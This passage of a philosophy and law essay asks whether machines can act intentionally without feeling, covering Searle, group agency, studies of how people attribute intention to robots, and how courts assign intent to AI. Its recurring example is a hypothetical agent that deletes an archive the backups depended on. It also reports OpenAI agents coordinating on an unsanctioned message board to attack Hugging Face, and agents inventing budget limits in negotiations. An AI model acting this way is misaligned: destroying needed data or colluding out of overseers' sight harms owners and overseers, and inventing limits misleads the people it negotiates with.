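A bacterium breaks down without sugar, but few people think it feels anything when this happens. Someone who doubts that machines act may therefore appeal to feeling rather than survival. On this view, the disk-space agent could plan, adjust to failure and earn the money that keeps it running, and still do nothing intentionally, because deleting the archive would not feel like anything to it.

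### What "subjectivity" covers

Discussions of this view often use the word "subjectivity", which can mean felt experience (phenomenal consciousness), such as the feeling of pain. It can also mean the capacity to think of oneself as oneself, which Baker thought intending requires. People also use it for knowledge of one's own mental states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) notes that some accounts take consciousness itself to consist in monitoring those states.

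Conscious experience and self-knowledge can occur separately. A newborn baby presumably feels hunger without thinking of itself as itself. Claude could often tell that it had not meant to say "bread", which is a little self-knowledge, but this is no evidence that the slip felt like anything.

Semler also relies on a distinction drawn by Ned Block. A state is *access conscious* if its content is available to other mental systems, such as memory and reasoning. A philosophical zombie would pull its hand off a hot stove, remember the stove and warn others, so it would have access consciousness without feeling any pain. Semler takes it as obvious that moral agents need access consciousness, and asks whether they also need to feel.

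### The experience of raising an arm

The American philosopher John Searle answered Wittgenstein's question about the arm with the concept of an *intention in action*. McDowell (2011) explains it with the example of a pedestrian who intends to cross the street. When the light turns green, her earlier intention produces intentions in action, which make her legs move. For Searle, the action is the intention in action together with the movement it causes.

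Searle thought that an intention in action is normally part of an experience of acting. He discussed a patient, described by William James, who had lost the feeling in his arm. With his eyes shut, the patient tried to raise the arm while someone held it still, and he was surprised to find that it had not moved. Searle thought the patient had the experience of acting without the movement.

According to Cunning (1999), in *Agency and consciousness*, Searle is a leading defender of the view that consciousness of what one is doing is a component of every action. The argument against machines would then be short:

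1. An action consists of an intention in action and the movement it causes.
2. An intention in action is part of a conscious experience of acting.
3. Therefore, nothing without experiences can act.

The argument depends on the second premise, and James's patient gives it little support. His surprise shows that he was trying to raise his arm and expected it to rise, but not that a feeling made this an intention. Even if Wittgenstein's tickle accompanied every intention, it would not be an intention itself. *The Phenomenology of Agency* (2008) describes sceptics who think there is nothing it is like to be an agent. If they are right, people act without the experience that Searle describes.

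Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we distinguish a robot's raising its arm from its arm merely going up. A robot may raise its arm to flip a switch, but the arm merely goes up when a technician lifts it to check its alignment or a short circuit makes it jump. Hauser concludes that either robots have intentions or something other than intention separates actions from movements. Searle could accept that the robot's program controls the arm and still deny that this control is an intention. But he would need an argument, since the difference between raising an arm and an arm's rising exists for both humans and robots.

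### Thinking of Venus as the evening star

Another of Searle's arguments concerns intentionality, or aboutness, which a system needs in order to have any intentions. It allows for unconscious beliefs and intentions as long as they *could* be conscious.

The argument depends on what Searle called *aspectual shape*. Someone can think of Venus as the evening star without thinking of it as the morning star, although it is the same planet. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs the argument in detail. In outline, it runs:

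1. Unconscious beliefs and intentions really are about things.
2. Any state that is about something presents it under some aspect.
3. An unconscious state is only a state of the brain's neurons, and no state of neurons has an aspect in itself.
4. An unconscious state can therefore get its aspect only from how it would present things if it were conscious.
5. Therefore, every unconscious belief or intention could be conscious.

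Kriegel has some sympathy with the conclusion but thinks the third premise is the easiest to dispute. Neurons are causally related to things outside the head, and many philosophers hope to explain aspects through such relations. Kriegel also argues that Searle faces a dilemma about what gives a *conscious* thought its aspect. If it is a natural relation between the brain and the world, an unconscious state could presumably stand in the same relation. If it is not, Searle has to give up the idea that intentionality is part of nature.

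Hauser's computer example suggests how a machine's states could have aspects. His printer stands east of his computer, so the computer sends electricity east when it initialises the printer. If he moved the printer to the west, the computer would still initialise it but would no longer send electricity east. Hauser concludes that the computer acts under the aspect "initialise the printer". Similarly, we could change the archive's size or move the backups to find out whether the disk-space agent deletes the archive as a large old file or as the file that the backups depend on.

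Searle would call this mere "as if" intentionality. We also say that water "tries" to reach the bottom of a hill, and he thought that if we took such talk literally, everything would have a mind. Hauser replies that we already distinguish literal uses from figurative ones. It seems literal to say that an operating system recognised a print command, and figurative to say that it erased someone's files out of hatred.

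Tests like Hauser's cannot separate every pair of aspects. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, so a brain state with a causal link to one has the same link to the other. Searle used this puzzle, from the philosopher W. V. Quine, to argue that causal relations are not enough to separate such aspects, but he did not explain how consciousness would separate them. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that he gives no more reason to connect intentionality with consciousness than with relative humidity or the time of day.

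Fodor and Lepore also doubt that an unconscious state could always become conscious and remain the same state. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, your guesses match its first letter and number of syllables more often than chance. Once you remember the word, you can say it and explain it. Since becoming conscious changes so much of what the state does, they think it may have become a different state.

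Searle held that when we attribute an unconscious mental state to someone, we are describing their brain's power to cause conscious ones. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, objects that the same reasoning seems to make a seed an unconscious tree, because it can produce a tree.

Searle's argument, if it succeeds, shows only that a system with intentions must be capable of consciousness. To conclude that machines have no intentions, someone would still have to show that machines are incapable of it. Kriegel thinks "could be conscious" here means that the laws of psychology allow it. Nobody knows what those laws imply for a language model.

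### On autopilot and asleep

Semler thinks it is easy to show that action does not require consciousness, because people often drive without being aware of every press of the brake. Cunning also argues that people sometimes act with no awareness of what they are doing. Such actions are not intentional by Anscombe's test, but she was concerned with whether agents know what they are doing, not with how acting feels.

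The driving example has two weaknesses. A driver who cannot remember stopping at a red light may have experienced seeing it and then forgotten. The driver is also a conscious person, even if some of her movements are not conscious, so the example shows at most that an agent need not be conscious on a particular occasion. Semler distinguishes this from the claim that an agent need not be a conscious being at all, which is what she wants to show.

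Semler's argument from mental states is better. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but the belief does not feel like anything. Thea may want a marker to write on the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. The leading theories of belief explain it by what it represents, what it causes or how well it makes sense of behaviour. Semler finds that only theories that explain desire in terms of pleasure require a feeling, and she thinks they confuse a desire with the pleasure of satisfying it. If she is right about beliefs, desires and intentions, anyone who says that an agent must be conscious *sometimes* has to explain what its conscious moments contribute to an action that involves no feeling. Searle tried to explain this with his argument about aspects.

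Sleepwalking seems to support the opposite view. In 1987 a Canadian man, Kenneth Parks, drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. He said he had been asleep, and a jury acquitted him. He had to steer and find the house, so his behaviour was complicated and responsive to his surroundings. If he was asleep, most people would say he did not kill her intentionally. One explanation is that he had no conscious experience of what he was doing.

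But sleepwalkers are also usually unable to explain what they are doing, consider reasons against it or remember much of it later. In Block's terms, they have lost much of their access consciousness, which could explain our judgement without appeal to feeling. They may also feel something, since many adults who sleepwalk recall fragments of something like a dream. If Parks was having such a dream, he had experiences and still did not intend to kill his mother-in-law. To isolate the contribution of feeling, we would need someone who could reason, remember and answer questions normally but felt nothing, and nobody has found such a person.

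### Pride and shame

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, which appeared in 2009, Kenneth Einar Himma defends a requirement for *moral* agency. He says that a moral agent must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong, and he thinks both capacities presuppose consciousness. His argument from accountability is the clearest:

1. A moral agent is accountable for what it does.
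2. To hold something accountable is to treat it as open to praise and blame.
3. Praise and blame are rational responses only to beings that can feel states such as pride and shame.
4. Therefore, only conscious beings are moral agents.

The crucial third premise is plausible if the purpose of blame is to make someone feel ashamed. But people also blame others to state that an act was wrong, to demand compensation or to change what happens next. Semler accepts that praising an unfeeling agent to make it happy would be pointless, but she thinks such an agent could still *deserve* praise if it helped a stranger because helping was right.

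Himma's conclusion also leaves the question of intention open. He counts dogs as agents because they perform acts, but not as moral agents, since they cannot deliberate about reasons. A machine that lacks conscious experience might likewise act intentionally without being blameworthy.

A machine would need moral concepts to be a moral agent, and it may be unable to grasp what is wrong with causing pain if it has never felt any. Semler replies that an unfeeling agent could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people behave. She thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations. A man can understand that women's experiences at work matter without having had those experiences himself. But he has had other bad experiences, and Véliz thinks people can understand pains they have never had because they have felt some pleasure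 and pain. Semler admits that her reply is partly speculative, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, but she argues that the other side still has to explain why one small experience of pain would make so much difference.

### Three judges

Companies may already be agents that feel nothing. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organisations such as companies and states can have beliefs and aims that are not simply those of their members. Their best-known example concerns a court with three judges. Suppose that a builder must pay damages only if he had a valid contract and did something it forbade:

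| | Was the contract valid? | Did he do what it forbade? | Must he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority opinions contradict each other. A court that decided every question by majority vote would hold that both conditions were met and that the builder owed nothing. To avoid this, the judges could vote only on the first two questions and derive the third answer from the results. The court would then order the builder to pay, although two of its three judges think he should not.

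List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other ways of voting face the same difficulty. On connected questions like these, no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, gives every member an equal say and treats every question alike. To be consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a view that would not have won a majority vote among its members.

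The example shows that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements, but not that the group is an agent, since a spreadsheet could apply the same rule to the votes. List and Pettit therefore also require a group to keep its judgements consistent over time and to act on them. A company might adopt a policy in this way, even if most of its directors would have voted against it, and then carry it out by hiring staff, buying equipment and turning down offers.

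List and Pettit do not need to suppose that the company feels anything. However, Semler notes that a group's members are conscious, so someone could argue that the group's agency depends on their consciousness. For example, the judges on a court know what a contract is, listen to the witnesses and decide how to vote, and the court would decide nothing if they all fell into a dreamless sleep.

A language model learned from text that conscious people wrote, so one could say that it also borrows its agency from them, but those people take no part in what it does now. The judges have to think about each new case, whereas the model would run in the same way if all the writers had died. Even if its grasp of what a contract is comes from them, it can use that grasp without them. If the model acts intentionally, it does so without any conscious being working out its next step.

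Companies are only weak evidence that an agent could exist with no consciousness anywhere in it, because every company has conscious people in it. But the objection that a company's agency really belongs to those people does not apply to the disk-space agent once it is working alone.

### Points of view without feelings

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, hold that basic agency does not require consciousness, since a bacterium has basic agency. They still deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, because these systems work within objectives that people set. In their view, a fully autonomous agent must also be able to examine and revise its own values and see itself as entitled to choose its ends. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because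 training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise.

The comparison supports their claim about autonomy better than their claim about agency, because a person whose upbringing left her unable to question her role in life can still cook dinner intentionally.

Formosa and colleagues allow that future systems without consciousness might have limited moral agency. They describe an imaginary toaster that turns on a warning light because it has concluded that it ought to warn people about the heat. The toaster can do too little to be of much interest, but a system that weighed moral considerations in a wide range of unfamiliar situations might count as a limited moral agent. They explore this possibility without arguing that consciousness is unnecessary, and they admit that such a system might only appear to deliberate.

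The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith separates ability from feeling more sharply. In Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (September 2026), he was asked about an incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The agents had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. He said that such systems can do extraordinary things "without having the beginnings of an inner life".

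Godfrey-Smith uses "subjectivity" in yet another sense, to mean having a point of view. He thinks it evolved together with agency, because an animal has to combine information about its surroundings to act well. A point of view need not involve feeling. He says a plant has one to some extent, and an industrial robot has the beginnings of one if it uses all its senses to guide its movements and learns from the results. He places language models very low on this scale, because he sees them as maps of language use that produce a plausible continuation when prompted.

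That seems a fair description of a model that only answers questions. The disk-space agent is closer to his robot, although it learns less than the robot does. Godfrey-Smith says he is cautious about the newest systems. By his own standard, an agent with tools could have more of a point of view than a chatbot running on the same model, without feeling any more than the chatbot does.

### If nobody can detect it

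Godfrey-Smith thinks felt experience depends on a nervous system with large-scale electrical rhythms of the kind scalp electrodes can record. These rhythms seem to play a part in attention in both flies and people. If he is right, an engineer could look inside a computer and establish that it lacks these rhythms. But the evidence for the theory comes from animals with nervous systems, so we cannot easily use it to determine whether something built differently could feel in some other way.

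If intention requires feeling, and no outside evidence could settle whether a machine feels anything, then we could never establish whether the machine intended to delete the archive. We cannot directly observe other people's feelings either. Their having the same kind of brain as we do is a reason to think they feel, but that reason does not extend to the machine.

Two engineers who disagreed about whether the disk-space agent feels anything could still agree about which commands it will run, what plan it is following and how to stop it, but they might disagree about whether switching it off could wrong it. Formosa and colleagues suggest that only conscious beings can be owed moral consideration for their own sake, so an unfeeling machine could have duties without being owed any. But in *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that autonomy can give something moral standing even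 if nothing can go well or badly for it, so that showing a machine has no welfare would not settle how we may treat it.

Behdadi and Munthe (2020) consider the debate about artificial moral agents to have no practical effect. They propose asking instead how far to include such systems in practices that normally assume everyone involved is a moral agent. Semler thinks that answering this kind of question requires reasons specific to the practice. For example, someone who opposes letting a competent but unfeeling machine pass sentence on criminals has to say what feeling would add. One answer is that a judge should have some idea of what it is like to be afraid or locked up before sending anyone to prison. That would be a reason to bar the machine from being a judge even if it passed every sentence intentionally.

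## How do ordinary observers and courts attribute intention to machines?

People attribute intentions to machines every day without first settling whether the machines feel anything, and they need little prompting. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film of triangles and a circle moving about. Any intention behind the movements was the filmmakers'. Yet the viewers described a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), an overview of why people see human qualities in AI systems.

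### Ellis in the kitchen

*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) compared how people judge a person and a robot in the same situations. Ninety university students saw captioned pictures of a character called Ellis, who was a woman for 47 of them and a humanoid robot for the other 43. In the eight captions, Ellis did things such as mop the floor, burn a cake, break a glass and lie about having cooked the dinner. The students rated, on a seven-point scale, how intentional each behaviour was.

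The average rating was essentially the same for the woman (4.14) and the robot (4.16). The students thought the woman had somewhat more control over her actions than the robot did (4.61 against 4.08). They also found the same kinds of explanation about equally plausible for both in roughly 80 per cent of the comparisons.

The captions may partly explain why the students saw the robot's behaviour as intentional. "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner" implies that Ellis meant to deceive someone, so a student who accepted the caption could hardly call the lie an accident. Thellman and colleagues also point out that people who watch Donald Duck chase two chipmunks understand that he is angry, without believing that he exists. The students may likewise have attributed intentions to the robot without believing that it really had them.

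In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 Italian speakers 34 scenes, each made of three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. A slider under each scene let participants reject a mental explanation of what iCub was doing, such as curiosity, in favour of a mechanical one, such as a calibration. Scores ran from 0 for a purely mechanical explanation to 100 for a purely mental one.

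The average was 40.73, a slight lean towards mechanical explanations, but averages for individual scenes ranged from about 10 for the most mechanical to 78 for the most mental. Of the 89 people who knew nothing about robots, 27 leaned towards mental explanations overall. This group also tended to push the slider towards one end or the other.

The score of 40.73 is hard to compare with the score a human being would get. When Marchesi and colleagues tried a version of the questionnaire with photographs of a person, participants found the task very strange, because people don't normally explain human movements in terms of motor calibration. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* adds that the questionnaire covers only one type of robot and relies on pictures, so it cannot measure how people respond to a robot they have met.

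Interacting with a robot seems to make people attribute more intention to it. In *Attributing Intentionality to Artificial Agents*, Parenti, Marchesi and colleagues (2023) had people do an interactive task with a virtual robot. Afterwards, they attributed more intentionality to it, whichever type of behaviour it had displayed. If they had been picking up signs of intention in the robot's behaviour, we would expect the type of behaviour to matter.

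### Judging the harm or the aim

People may see an intention in a machine without giving it much weight when they judge what the machine did. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) ran dozens of experiments with 5,904 people in the United States. Each person read about an event, randomly attributed to either a human or a machine, and judged it.

They summarised the results in the slogan that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains the statistical model behind it. Condemnation of a machine rises with the harm people perceive, and intention hardly matters. Condemnation of a human rises with the perceived harm multiplied by the perceived intention, so serious but unintended harm attracts little condemnation.

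The model predicts that people would forgive a technician who accidentally lost last month's records more readily than a software agent that did the same. If the loss looked deliberate, they would judge the technician more harshly than the agent. Most people seem to judge machines mainly by outcomes, as a consequentialist would, and to give intentions a little more weight when judging each other, which is closer to Abelard's view.

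When Hidalgo and colleagues asked people how intentional each action was, the ratings for humans had two peaks, one for a lot of intention and one for very little, while the ratings for machines had only one. People seem ready to say that a person either meant an action or didn't, but they seem to treat a machine's intention as less clear-cut rather than absent.

The overall pattern is more reliable than any one experiment. In an earlier study by other researchers, people blamed a human repairman for diverting a runaway train towards one miner to save four, but blamed a robot for *not* diverting it. When Hidalgo's team repeated this with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. The participants in the team's own experiments all lived in one country and were responding to written stories. The book also covers only how people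 judge machines, not how they should.

### A five-minute video

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos, or none. The videos had the same introduction, conclusion and account of how language models learn, but one presented the models as machines, one as tools and one as companions. All the participants then rated how far they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

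People who watched the companion video attributed these capacities to the models more fully than the other groups did. The same result appeared nine months later with 604 new participants. The machine and tool videos did not change people's beliefs about mental capacities, but the machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

All the groups rated the same technology, so the difference between them can only have come from the video. If a few minutes of video could have led someone to believe that a language model has intentions, that belief is weak evidence about the model.

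Familiarity is also associated with stronger attributions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which most of a representative sample of Americans attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more. Frequent users may have learned something about the system that others have missed, or fluent conversation may influence people more as they have more of it, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

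### What a biased detector can tell us

Freire and colleagues give several reasons why people see minds in things so easily. One is evolutionary, since an animal loses very little by mistaking a rustling bush for a predator but may die if it makes the opposite mistake. Another is that, until recently, almost everything that could hold a varied conversation was a person. They call the result *linguistic pareidolia*, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, credited it with understanding because of a few superficial cues.

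When people attribute intentions to a machine, the attribution can come from their own dispositions, so a claim that the machine has intentions needs independent support. Some of these attributions may still be correct. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, but it doesn't show that there is no fire. People also attribute intentions to each other on slight evidence, and are usually right.

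The overview also says there is no strong evidence that present AI systems have the intentionality or agency people see in them. This is more persuasive for a chatbot than for the disk-space agent, because the argument rests partly on the point that producing text falls short of autonomous behaviour. The overview makes that point about language models by themselves, and an agent that deletes files and checks the result does more than produce text. There is also some of the independent evidence that Freire and colleagues ask for. For example, Claude wrote towards a rhyme that researchers had planted, though that is a very modest aim.

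Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to one another, and now to machines, in particular social settings, rather than a property of an individual system. They also warn that companies benefit from calling their products "agentic", because the label helps shift blame from the company to the software.

The warning is sensible whatever agency turns out to be. The general claim is harder to accept, because if agency were only a matter of how observers treat something, Heider and Simmel's viewers could not have been mistaken in treating the triangles as agents. The claim works better as an account of institutions, since some of them, such as courts, openly decide what counts as someone's act.

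### How courts find an intention

A court cannot observe what a defendant intended, so it relies on what the defendant did and said. In contract law, those words and actions are often all that matters. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, illustrate this with the American case of Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), in which Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious.

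Criminal courts care more about what was going on in the defendant's mind. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, ranks four mental states by how blameworthy they are. Suppose a human technician deletes the archive and last month's records are lost:

- She acts with **purpose** if she wants the records gone, perhaps to ruin a colleague.
- She acts with **knowledge** if she only wants free space, but is practically certain that the records will be lost.
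- She acts with **recklessness** if she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk to the records and goes ahead anyway.
- She acts with **negligence** if the risk never occurs to her, although a reasonable technician would have thought of it.

Lawyers say that the vengeful technician has *direct* intent, because she is trying to destroy the records. Her colleague, who only wants to free up space but is practically certain that the records will be lost, has *indirect*, or oblique, intent. American tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, generally counts both as intending the result. In Garratt v. Dailey (1955), a five-year-old moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit on it. The Supreme Court of Washington held that he had the necessary intent if he was substantially certain that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he meant her no harm.

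So the law can treat a result as intended even if it would be a side effect under Ward and colleagues' test. A human technician who had read and understood the note about the backups could be liable for intentionally losing the records, even if she only wanted to free up space.

Gervais and Nay conclude from cases across several areas of law that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of anyone's inner states. Their conclusion fits contract law well but criminal law less well. They cite the US Supreme Court's decision in Morissette v. United States (1952) to show that juries ordinarily infer intent from circumstances. But intent could still be an inner state, just as an infection that a doctor infers from a fever is still in the patient. The jury in the sleepwalking case acquitted Kenneth Parks even though his conduct would normally have shown intent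 beyond doubt, so the jurors evidently considered more than his conduct.

Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law is the hardest area for their view. They oppose finding an AI system guilty of any crime, because punishment presupposes someone who can be blamed and sanctioned in a morally meaningful way.

### The company that knew

Courts already attribute intent to defendants without minds. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railway company for illegal discounts that its managers had given to a sugar company. The court attributed the managers' acts and purposes to the company.

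A court may also combine what different employees know, as a federal appeals court did in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. Suppose one employee of the company with the full disk knows that the backups depend on an old archive. Another knows that the software agent is about to delete old archives, and the two never speak. A court taking this approach would treat the company as knowing both facts, even though no single employee knows both.

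Gervais and Nay call this an explicit legal fiction, which courts justify by the need to hold powerful organisations to account. Some philosophers think companies really are agents, but a court can convict a company without agreeing with them. For the same reason, the practice does not support the idea that a machine has intentions. It may not even apply easily to machines, because the state of mind a court imputes to a company normally starts in an employee. If only the software had the information about the backups, a court would first have to decide whether to treat that as knowledge.

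Shruti Rajagopalan draws a related distinction between AI agents and older non-human legal persons, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has recognised such persons for two thousand years, she writes, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders, whom a court can question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent, by contrast, acts in practice but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is behind it. She argues that making it a legal person would be neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this problem.

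### Five factors

Gervais and Nay also reject legal personhood for AI, and they separate three questions that people tend to run together. *Status* is whether the system is a legal person with rights of its own. *Attribution* is how a court assigns intent and responsibility for what the system did. *Governance* covers the arrangements for managing risk and compensating victims, such as regulation and insurance. They think a court can treat a system's conduct as intentional, for a particular legal purpose, without giving the system any status at all. They propose five factors to guide it, which would apply to the disk-space agent roughly like this:

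| Factor | The disk-space agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Nobody told it which file to delete |
| Persistence towards a goal | If one deletion had freed no space, it would probably have tried another |
| Inducing people to rely on it | Its makers designed it to take over a job and report back, and the administrator relied on it |
| Opacity | Its developers have the log, but may be unable to explain the choice |
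| Where people deploy it | An ordinary office server, with no patients or children at risk |

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to show that current systems display some of these features. In fifty trials, an AI agent had to build a working server program while the software around it kept failing. It usually changed its approach instead of repeating a failed command, and it never swapped the task for an easier one, even when it gave up. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints.

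Persistence and initiative are reasonable evidence that a system is pursuing something, but a system is no closer to intending harm because its makers cannot explain it or because a hospital has installed it. Gervais and Nay include opacity and place of deployment as factors because a victim may be unable to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system, and because mistakes in a hospital are more dangerous. They accept that the same conduct could count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a prosecution. That is coherent as law, but it means that such a ruling is not evidence that the machine really intended anything.

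Gervais and Nay argue that attributing intent to a system does not make it a legal person, because responsibility always ends with people or firms. The system cannot own property, sue or pay a fine, and a court examines its conduct to decide what its developers, deployers and users should be held responsible for. They add that if courts ignored the system's apparent aims, each of these parties could use its autonomy as an excuse.

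In criminal law, their approach shifts attention from the deletion to the decision to release the agent. A vendor that had watched its agent delete archives people needed, and sold it without safeguards, might be reckless. A vendor that deliberately avoided testing might also be culpable, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Experiments on what a system pursues could therefore serve as evidence in court of what the vendor knew, even if the judge had no interest in machine minds.

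Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case in a federal court in Florida, shows that a court may not need to decide whether a machine had intentions. A fourteen-year-old boy took his own life after becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The plaintiff claimed that the defendants had designed and released a product that foreseeably endangered vulnerable users, which did not require showing that the chatbot meant him harm. The defendants described the chatbot as a neutral tool and its output as protected speech. In 2025 the court declined to dismiss the case on those grounds, a preliminary ruling that allowed claims to proceed without deciding whether anyone was liable.

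### Risky agents without intentions

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts should not have to determine how purposeful a system's conduct was. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) say that present AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. They worry that a company could escape liability that depends on intention by using a program in place of an employee. Where the law requires an intention, they say, courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Otherwise, courts should apply *objective standards*, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what anyone was thinking.

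The presumption is an acknowledged fiction. It is broader than indirect intent, which requires someone to be practically certain of the result, because it requires only that the result was foreseeable, even if nobody foresaw it. The disk-space agent would count as intending to lose the records if the loss was foreseeable, even if it had never read about the backups.

Ayres and Balkin argue for objective standards on the grounds that a program has no freedom of its own to protect. When the state prosecutes someone for making threats online, the US Supreme Court requires proof that the speaker had some awareness of how others would take the words. Without that rule, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. A program does not hold back out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the rule to its makers.

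One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is a language model that answers a question about someone's criminal record with a list of invented crimes. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must normally prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask what the model knew or disregarded. They would treat it like a defectively designed product and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent such output. People who use a model do have intentions, so someone who deliberately gets defamatory text from it and publishes it would still face the ordinary rules.

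Gervais and Nay present this proposal as an example of denying that machines can have intentions. The two sides are closer than that suggests, because both would let a court ascribe intent to a program for legal purposes and both put liability on people and firms. They differ more in what a court would examine. In the disk-space case, Gervais and Nay would have it consider how independently and persistently the agent pursued its goal. Ayres and Balkin would have it ask whether a reasonable vendor would have made the agent check for backups before deleting anything, and whether a reasonable administrator would have kept a separate copy. Courts are used to answering these last two questions, and the answers do not depend on any theory of machine intention.

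A standard of reasonable care also has a weakness, because a developer can say the harm was unforeseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, expects developers to argue that the particular chain of events was too novel or obscure for anyone to predict, and maintains that this reasoning misplaces responsibility. The vendor of the disk-space agent could truthfully say that it never imagined a backup system that stored last month's records as changes to a two-year-old file. But it could hardly be surprised that an agent with permission to delete old files eventually deleted one that somebody needed.
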